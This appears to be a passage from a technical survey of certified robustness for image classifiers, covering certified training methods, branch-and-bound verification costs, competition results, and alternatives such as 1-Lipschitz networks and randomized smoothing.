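| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 |

The paper says that widening the networks improved certified accuracy in all settings, but IBP at 8/255 is an exception. Most of the gains are under one percentage point, so differences between training seeds could account for some of them.

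Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with five-layer, nine-layer, narrow and wide networks. The wide CNN-7 gave very good trade-offs for every training method, but some of the best trade-offs came from other networks. For SABR, standard CNN-7 networks made up more than half of the combined front, mainly at higher certified accuracy. The front for MTL-IBP included three standard CNN-7 networks and one five-layer network.

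The average times per test image, in seconds, show how the cost varied under the 300-second cutoff, which, as they warn, may favour smaller networks:

| Training method | Five layers | Narrow CNN-7 | Nine layers | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.16 | 2.48 | 3.99 | 4.66 |
| SABR | 10.64 | 13.95 | 18.91 | 21.36 |
| MTL-IBP | 9.32 | 16.61 | 13.60 | 13.98 |

For IBP and SABR, the wide networks take the longest to verify, so a longer cutoff would probably help them most. But for MTL-IBP, the wide networks take less time than the narrow ones. Their average of 13.98 seconds means that at most 4.7% of the images can have reached the 300-second cutoff, whereas the wide MTL-IBP network in the 2026 competition timed out on 14.33% even with 1,000 seconds. Tuning with CROWN may have selected wide networks that are unusually easy to verify. If so, using CROWN as a stand-in and setting a short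 cutoff both disadvantage wide networks that can be certified only with a long verifier run.

### The largest datasets

ImageNet64 has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. De Palma and colleagues report these results at a radius of 1/255, with the last three rows taken from earlier publications:

| Training method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
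| Exp-IBP | 22.73 | 13.30 |
| MTL-IBP | 20.15 | 12.13 |
| CC-IBP | 19.62 | 11.87 |
| SortNet | 14.79 | 9.54 |
| CROWN-IBP | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| IBP | 15.96 | 6.13 |

They gave branch and bound up to 1,800 seconds per image on their own networks, but could stop a search early if it seemed likely to time out. Without early stopping, timeouts on 1% of the validation images would take 250 hours.

To limit verification time, they tried branch and bound only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, and they suspect that smaller values would give better trade-offs. This restriction also favours Exp-IBP. With an attack loss of 0.3 and an IBP loss of 8, α = 0.05 gives a loss of about 0.69 for MTL-IBP but only 0.35 for Exp-IBP, which is much closer to pure adversarial training. Exp-IBP's lead in the table may therefore come partly from the limit on verification time.

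A faster verifier could raise these scores by only a limited amount. The Exp-IBP network misclassifies 77.27% of the unchanged images, and no verifier can certify those. Even if the network were robust on every other image, perfect verification would add at most 9.43 points. On TinyImageNet, verification of the standard CNN-7 from the competition left only 2.36% of the images undecided, so nearly all of the network's failures are wrong labels or real counterexamples.

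Better training has helped more than branch and bound. On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues reported 37.56% standard and 26.09% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP. With the same architecture, Kaulen and colleagues found settings that reached 39.80% and 30.45%. They used a different verifier, but verification cannot explain the higher standard accuracy, and the gain in certified accuracy is larger than the 2.44 points branch and bound added to the older network.

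A similar search on ImageNet64 would take a long time even without branch and bound. The TinyImageNet search for MTL-IBP took 1,577 hours. ImageNet64 has almost 13 times as many training images, but De Palma and colleagues trained on it for half as many passes through the data. At the same speed per image, 300 trials would take about 10,000 hours, or 14 months on one GPU. Kaulen and colleagues did not go beyond TinyImageNet.

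Verification still limits accuracy indirectly, because it rules out networks that nobody can certify. De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with 57.70% accuracy under attack on full-size ImageNet, at the larger radius of 4/255. Image size is one obstacle to certifying such networks, but even networks with small inputs can be too hard to certify if training has not prepared them for verification. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues used PGD to train a network on MNIST, whose images have only 784 pixels, for a radius of 0.1. Its accuracy under attack was 98.97%, but MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, whereas an IBP-trained network reached a certified accuracy of 98.26%.

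### A new image needs its own proof

Each proof covers the box around one image. A certified accuracy of 64% suggests that the verifier would certify about 64% of new images of the same kind, but it doesn't show which ones. If a system may act only on certified inputs, it has to run the verifier on each image it receives.

A proof for an input met in use guarantees less than a proof counted in certified accuracy. On a test set, the verifier checks the margins of the correct class. In use, nobody knows the correct class, so the verifier can only check that the predicted class stays the same throughout the box, and a wrong prediction can pass this check.

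The check does protect against an attacker who changes an image by at most ε. The original then lies in the box of radius ε around the received image, so a proof for that box shows that the network gives both images the same label. But the attacker can still cause refusals. The box around the received image can extend up to 2ε from the original, so the check may fail even if the original is certified at ε. To rule this out, the network would have to be robust at 2ε around the original, and test-set scores at ε do not measure that.

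An IBP check takes about twice as long as classifying the image. If classification takes one millisecond, the check takes about two. Kaulen and colleagues measured an average of 47 seconds for complete verification of MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, which is about 24,000 times as long as the IBP check. A search that runs to the 1,000-second cutoff takes about 500,000 times as long. The average could be higher in use, because the verifier could no longer skip misclassified images.

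Suppose one image arrives every second. IBP would be idle almost all the time. Complete verification on a single H100 would finish about 76 images in the first hour and leave 3,524 waiting, the last of which would wait about 46 hours. Keeping up would take at least 48 GPUs, and some images would still take almost 17 minutes, because adding GPUs to handle more images at once does not speed up any single search.

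A 100-second cutoff reduces the average to about 7.5 seconds per image, so eight GPUs could keep up. That may be acceptable for sorting medical scans overnight, but it is far too slow for a car, which travels almost 1.4 kilometres in 100 seconds at 50 km/h. An attacker could also send images chosen to take a long time to verify, and the system would need a safe response to every timeout.

A system that needs an immediate answer is therefore limited to fast bounds. For the MTL-IBP networks of De Palma and colleagues, relying on IBP alone lowers certified accuracy by less than one point at 8/255, but at 2/255 IBP certifies none of the images.

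Verification before deployment is enough for some other purposes. A researcher comparing training methods needs a score for each network, not a proof for each future image. A buyer may only want to know how often a network resists small changes. If a verifier certifies 6,604 of 10,000 randomly chosen images, then with 95% confidence the network is correct and robust on at least about 65% of new images from the same source. That estimate no longer holds if the camera, the lighting or the mix of subjects changes.

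Proofs made in advance can also cover future inputs if the network takes few input values. Ladner and colleagues describe a specification format that can express safety constraints as well as robustness around a single image. A network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions may receive only a few measurements, such as distance, speed and direction. A verifier can then prove a safety constraint for ranges of these values, which covers every later input in those ranges without another run. Photographs have thousands of input values, and a small box around each known image covers almost none of the images a camera might produce.

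## Ways to reduce the cost

A shorter time limit or early stopping reduces the compute spent on verification without changing how the search works. Larger reductions require a faster verifier, a network that is easier to verify, or a different kind of certificate. A faster verifier doesn't change the network's accuracy, but the other two options usually do.

### Reusing proofs within one search

Branch and bound often proves the same fact many times. For example, in the earlier pair of neurons with inputs z and z − 1, here called A and B, A cannot be inactive while B is active. If the verifier splits on A, then on five other neurons, and then on B, it may prove this separately in 32 branches.

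BICCOS, a 2024 method that Ladner and colleagues list among the components of α,β-CROWN, turns such proofs into cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear constraint that removes part of the relaxed problem but no real counterexample. If s is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the constraint here is

s(B) ≤ s(A)

If the verifier has discarded a case that fixes the states of m neurons, a counterexample can match at most m − 1 of those states. The verifier uses a multiplier to add this constraint to the bounds of other cases, much as β-CROWN adds split conditions. The relaxation lets each state take any value between 0 and 1, so the constraint can tighten a bound even before the verifier splits any of the m neurons.

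A constraint that lists every split in a branch would be useless, because every other branch differs from that branch in at least one state. BICCOS therefore drops some of the states and checks that the bound stays positive without them. In the example, it drops the five neurons between A and B. Shorter constraints apply in more branches, but finding them requires computing more bounds, and each one adds a multiplier to optimise. They help less when a proof depends on many neurons at once. In the earlier network with ten pairs and a margin of 0.5, every constraint would have to include all ten pairs, so each would exclude very little.

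### Cutting away the part of the box that is already safe

Clip-and-Verify, a method from 2025, uses linear bounds to shrink the box. The toy network with two neurons shows how much this can save. Its first linear bound was

margin ≥ 0.5 − x₁

This is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. The verifier can cut the range of x₁ from [−1, 1] to [0.5, 1] and compute the bound again. The input z of each neuron now lies between −0.5 and 2, so the upper side of its triangle is 0.8z + 0.4. The two inputs add up to 2x₁, which gives

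h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

The margin is therefore at least 0.1, and the proof is complete without a single split. Ordinary branch and bound needed five cases.

Photographs benefit less from this step. A linear bound can shrink the range of a pixel value only if moving that value across its whole range changes the bound by more than the shortfall, which is how far the bound is below zero. In the toy network, x₁ changes the bound by 2 and the shortfall is 0.5, so three quarters of the range is removed. When the bound depends on 3,072 values, a single value rarely changes it by more than the shortfall unless the bound is already close to zero. Clip-and-Verify also uses linear constraints, including those from ReLU splits, to narrow the ranges of neurons inside the network, which is more promising for image classifiers.

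Neither method reduces accuracy or weakens the proof. Both aim to reduce the number of cases by taking more time on each one, so the saving varies between networks. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge considerable recent progress in complete verification but say that hard problems often remain infeasible within a reasonable compute budget.

### What separates the tools in practice

The 2026 competition compared whole verifiers, so it cannot isolate the effect of one technique, but it does show how much the implementation matters. One benchmark has 200 images from TinyImageNet, a residual network and a limit of 100 seconds per image. The proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could prove. These are the results of five tools:

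| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Bright | 104 | 36 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 35 | 165 |

SuperSimple runs an attack and then CROWN with optimised slopes, but never splits a neuron. It has a zero in the second column, so every proof on this benchmark came from a stronger method. Bright combines optimised slopes and β multipliers with branch and bound, which makes it close to α,β-CROWN without the cutting planes. The 35 additional proofs from α,β-CROWN may come partly from the cuts, but Bright is also newer and still in development. Vibecheck found the same number of proofs with a different mix of techniques.

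How Vibecheck was built may matter more for future costs than its score. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It scored 97% of α,β-CROWN's total in the main track. Developing a competitive verifier used to take a research group years. If it now takes months, building a verifier for a particular network becomes more realistic, although someone still has to test its proofs.

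A verifier that reports far more proofs than its competitors may also be unsound. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The proposers of the transformer benchmark had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, so this version may fail to expose unsound verifiers, as Ladner and colleagues point out. The competition results therefore don't show whether ACT's lead comes from a real advance or a bug.

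### Letting a program choose the settings

A verifier has many settings, including the splitting rule, the batch size, the number of steps for optimising slopes and the time spent on cuts. The best values depend on the network. Changing the splitting rule alone halved the number of timeouts in one of the earlier experiments.

A program can tune the verifier's settings automatically, as with the training settings in the previous section. It tries combinations of settings on a sample of images, records how many images the verifier decides and how long it takes, and then tries more combinations similar to the ones that did best. Kaulen and Hoos used this method on α,β-CROWN in 2026. The final comparison should use images outside the sample, because a configuration can do well on the sample by luck.

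Testing 50 verifier configurations on 100 difficult images, with a cutoff of 100 seconds per image, takes up to 139 hours, slightly more than verifying one MTL-IBP network with the standard settings. The search saves time overall if the same configuration is then used for ten similar networks, or if the search program drops poor configurations after a few images.

Tuning also makes published scores harder to compare, since a tuned verifier can raise one network's certified accuracy without any change in training. NeuralSAT avoids this problem by running on every benchmark without tuning. It decided 2,637 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, but the two programs differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference of 527 to tuning. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tool tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

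### Sixty difficult problems

The benchmark most relevant to mixed losses is Challenging Certified Training, which Konstantin Kaulen proposed for the 2026 competition. It uses the six MTL-IBP networks with the 2,994 timeouts described earlier. Kaulen grouped the 10,000 test images of each network by how long α,β-CROWN had taken with its standard configuration, then drew ten images per network:

| Original running time | Images per network | Total |
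|---|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| no answer after 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |

This sample is designed to show differences between good verifiers. Timeouts make up 30% of it but only 5% of the original runs, so a tool's success rate on the sample is not an estimate of its success rate on a test set.

The competition allowed six hours for the whole benchmark, an average of 360 seconds per problem, on an A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 problems, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11. That was the best result, and it earned the full 100 points because the scores are relative to the best tool. Vibecheck's total score and its scores on other benchmarks imply that it decided at least 33.

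These results are not evidence that verifiers have improved on the hardest images. With more time, α,β-CROWN originally decided 42 of the same 60 problems, so this time it left at least four undecided that it had solved before. It may not have solved any of the 18 that originally timed out. A future tool that decides more than 42 must have solved at least one of those 18, so 42 is a more useful target than the winning score.

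### Training for stable neurons

Making a network easier to verify can save more time than improving the search, because many images then never reach branch and bound. The simplest way is to increase α, the weight on the IBP loss. Kaulen and colleagues found that, at 2/255, networks trained with IBP alone took about a sixth as long to verify as MTL-IBP networks. However, training with IBP alone lowers both standard and certified accuracy. The times are also averages over networks that differ in many settings, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly verification time falls as α alone rises.

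In 2019, Xiao and colleagues took a more direct approach by adding a term to adversarial training that rewards stable ReLUs. The term uses the product l·u of the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input, which is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one. They passed this product through tanh, which levels off at both ends, so the term has little effect on neurons that are far from becoming stable. They also penalised the absolute size of all weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. The method was designed to speed up verification, but its accuracy was low, at 61.12% standard and 45.93% certified for 2/255 in the comparison by De Palma and colleagues.

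IBP-R replaced the tanh with the area of the triangle relaxation. Its loss is

IBP-R loss = attack loss on an enlarged box + ρ · total area of the triangles + a penalty on the weights

A neuron with input limits −2 and 2 has a triangle of area 2. Training can reduce this area by narrowing the range or shifting it. Narrowing the range to [−1, 1] reduces the area to 0.5, and shifting it to [−0.5, 3.5] reduces the area to 0.875, although the range is as wide as before. Once a neuron is stable, its area is zero and the penalty no longer affects it. Unlike the tanh term, the area keeps growing as a neuron becomes more unstable, so the penalty is strongest for the worst relaxations.

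IBP-R had 78.19% standard and 61.97% certified accuracy at 2/255, about the same as COLT, an older method that trains the network one layer at a time. IBP-R took 2.6 hours to train, compared with 8.5 for COLT on the same GPU. At 8/255, IBP-R's certified accuracy was 27.87%, well below that of methods that train directly on IBP bounds.

A variant of IBP-R removes the penalty for any training image on which the attack succeeds, because a tight relaxation cannot help prove robustness that does not hold. At 8/255, this raised standard accuracy from 51.43% to 52.74% and lowered certified accuracy slightly, to 27.55%. At 2/255, the change did not help.

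The IBP-R experiments measure verification time only to compare splitting rules on trained networks. De Palma and colleagues did not time verification on matching networks trained with and without the area penalty, so it is unknown how much time the penalty saves.

Relusplitter, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, supplies indirect evidence that stability matters. It takes a network, makes stable neurons unstable and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For example, suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron simply outputs z. On that range, the same output comes from

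2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both new ReLUs are unstable. The triangle relaxation allows this expression to reach z + 0.5, although its true value is exactly z. The classifier's accuracy and robustness are unchanged, but its robustness is harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 94. Some of the difficulty of verification therefore comes from how the weights express a function, and training could in principle remove it without making the classifier less accurate.

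### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. De Palma uses an adversarially trained teacher and a student with the same CNN-7 architecture. The student keeps its mixed loss, plus a term that compares the two networks' features, which are the inputs to the last linear layer.

CC-Dist adds distillation to CC-IBP. It blends the student's feature under attack with the IBP bounds on that feature, using the same α as the main loss. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the unchanged image to the farther end of the blended range. Suppose the student's feature is 1 under attack, its IBP bounds are 0 and 5, and the teacher's feature is 1.2. With α = 0.01, the blended range is [0.99, 1.04] and the penalty is about 0.04. With α = 0.5, the range is [0.5, 3] and the penalty is 3.24. The penalty mainly trains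 the student to match the teacher when α is small, and also to narrow its intervals when α is large.

De Palma trained six networks per method and allowed up to 600 seconds of verification per image. The last column is the difference between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy:

| Dataset and radius | Method | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
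| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 | 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 6.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 | 1.35 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 | 3.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 | 4.69 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 | 3.19 |
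| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 | 4.23 |

The accuracy gains are convincing. With six repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy overlap only at 8/255, where the gain in standard accuracy is still clear. The teacher has to be robust, because teachers with ordinary training gave worse results in a further test.

However, distillation probably does not make verification faster. The last column rises on all four benchmarks and in all eight of De Palma's comparisons for SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R, which means that more images survive the attack without a proof. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the difference grows by about 67 images per 10,000, which would add about 11 hours of verification if each ran for the full 600 seconds. When De Palma increased the weight of the distillation term at this radius, certified accuracy from fast bounds also peaked at a lower weight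 than certified accuracy from branch and bound.

A developer could instead combine a teacher with a larger α to get the old accuracy from a network that is easier to verify. De Palma's main experiments were designed to improve accuracy and do not test this option.

### Certificates that avoid the search

A 1-Lipschitz network needs no branch and bound because its architecture limits how fast the outputs can change. If no input value moves by more than ε, no class score moves by more than ε. In the worst case the correct score falls by ε while a rival's rises by ε, so

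certified radius = smallest margin on the unchanged image / 2

At ε = 2/255 (about 0.0078), a margin above 0.0157 is enough to prove that the prediction is robust. The check takes one ordinary pass through the network, and its running time is the same for every image.

This certificate requires restrictions on the network itself. For a linear layer to be 1-Lipschitz in this sense, the absolute values of the weights into each neuron must sum to at most 1. Ordinary ReLU networks with such weights tend to lose too much of their signal from layer to layer, so designers use other kinds of neuron. The certificate can't be expected to give a useful radius for a CNN-7 that has already been trained.

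SortNet, which De Palma calls the best-performing network of this type, does well at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2026 CC-Dist networks match SortNet's standard accuracy, but their certified accuracy is about five points lower, even with branch and bound. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. On ImageNet64 at 1/255, CC-Dist leads SortNet by about 14 points in standard accuracy and 5 points in certified accuracy.

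Most research on 1-Lipschitz networks uses a different limit on the perturbation, the Euclidean distance between the two images. This allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. The two limits are hard to convert into each other. The corners of the 2/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image are at a Euclidean distance of

√3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435

To cover the whole box, a Euclidean certificate has to reach its corners, which at 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Conversely, a proof for the 2/255 box guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.0078.

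Randomized smoothing also gives Euclidean certificates, and it works with any network. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, the label cannot change within a radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The true p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from the samples. The table gives the best radius it can certify with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, which requires every copy to get the same label:

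| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

Taking a thousand times as many samples extends the radius by a factor of only 2.5. Covering the 2/255 box is feasible because the winning class needs a probability of about 96%, but covering the 8/255 box with the same noise would take trillions of samples. Stronger noise reduces that number, but at σ = 1 the noise's standard deviation equals the entire range of pixel values, which leaves little of the image for the classifier to recognise.

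The guarantee also differs from a verifier's proof because it applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network's answer on the original image, and because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, 10,000 certificates could include about ten wrong ones on average. A user who needs a guarantee for every input cannot accept that, but someone estimating the robustness of a very large network often can. The amount of computation is predictable, and a GPU can process the copies in large batches.

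De Palma notes that Lipschitz bounds and smoothing both work best against Euclidean perturbations. When the perturbation is instead limited at each pixel, the 1-Lipschitz approach is worth trying at large radii, and smoothing is mainly a fallback for networks that no verifier can handle.

### Who should bear the cost

Kaulen and colleagues want certified training to produce networks that are quick to verify. They describe easing the computational burden of verification as its original purpose. Research on mixed losses moved away from this goal by accepting proofs that take more computation in exchange for better accuracy. Kaulen's competition benchmark is meant to reduce that burden through faster verifiers instead. Kaulen therefore supports work on both the networks and the verifiers, and the disagreement is over how much accuracy is worth giving up for a proof that takes less computation.

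At a radius of 8/255, there is a strong case for using verifiers that need little compute. Branch and bound added less than one point of certified accuracy to the best-known MTL-IBP network, and SortNet achieves higher certified accuracy than the ReLU networks without using branch and bound. Running a verifier for hundreds of GPU hours at this radius adds little except a narrower range for the true robust accuracy.

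At 2/255, the lead of mixed losses over plain IBP held up under a common protocol, across several seeds and in two independent rounds of tuning. For someone who verifies a network once before publishing or selling it, 131 GPU hours may be reasonable for a gain of 8 points in certified accuracy and 11 points in standard accuracy. No easier-to-verify ReLU network in these comparisons matches that result. Relusplitter suggests that such a network could exist, but not how to train it.

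Part of the accuracy loss attributed to making networks easy to verify came from poor tuning. With better settings, CROWN-IBP came within about four percentage points of the best mixed-loss networks in both standard and certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255. This result still relies on complete verification, so it shows that an older loss can be competitive, but not that its best networks can be certified with little compute.

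Better verifiers can help only with images that current verifiers leave undecided or take a long time to decide. In Kaulen's benchmark, they could therefore help much more with the wide network at 2/255, which has many timeouts, than with either network at 8/255. Verification algorithms have become faster over the years, but none has yet made purely adversarial training practical for certification.

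A faster verifier may not reduce total verification time by itself. If the cutoff stays at 1,000 seconds, an image whose verification never finishes still takes 1,000 seconds, even on a verifier that is ten times as fast. Verification takes less time on such images only if the user also cuts the limit to 100 seconds. Developers may prefer to keep the longer limit and train with a smaller α, using the faster verifier to raise accuracy rather than to reduce verification time.

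None of these methods makes verification fast enough to certify inputs during deployment. A tenfold speedup would reduce the average time from 47 to about 5 seconds, which is still thousands of times as long as an IBP check. The network must therefore be trained to suit a fast bound. Plain IBP training is not always necessary, because at 2/255 an MTL-IBP network checked with CROWN has only slightly lower certified accuracy than an IBP network and classifies far more images correctly. The IBP network may be the better choice for a system that refuses uncertified inputs, but a system that only flags them would usually benefit more from the MTL-IBP network's higher accuracy.

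### Choosing a route

The accuracies are for CIFAR-10, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The times depend on the hardware, so the table gives the number of passes through the network where possible.

| Need | Accuracy to expect | Time per input | Guarantee | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest certified accuracy at 2/255, measured once | 82%, 64% | tens of seconds on average, up to the cutoff | proof for the network | mixed loss with a robust teacher, then branch and bound |
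| Accurate labels at 2/255 and a fairly quick check | 80%, 51% | one CROWN computation | proof for the network | mixed loss, stopping after CROWN |
| An immediate check at 2/255 | 67%, 54% | about two passes | proof for the network | IBP training and IBP bounds |
| High certified accuracy at 8/255 | 55%, 40% | one or two passes | proof for the network | SortNet |
| Protection against small Euclidean changes | depends on the radius | one pass | proof for the network | a 1-Lipschitz network |
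| A certificate for a network too large to verify | depends on the noise and radius | often thousands of passes | high probability, for the vote over noisy copies | randomized smoothing |
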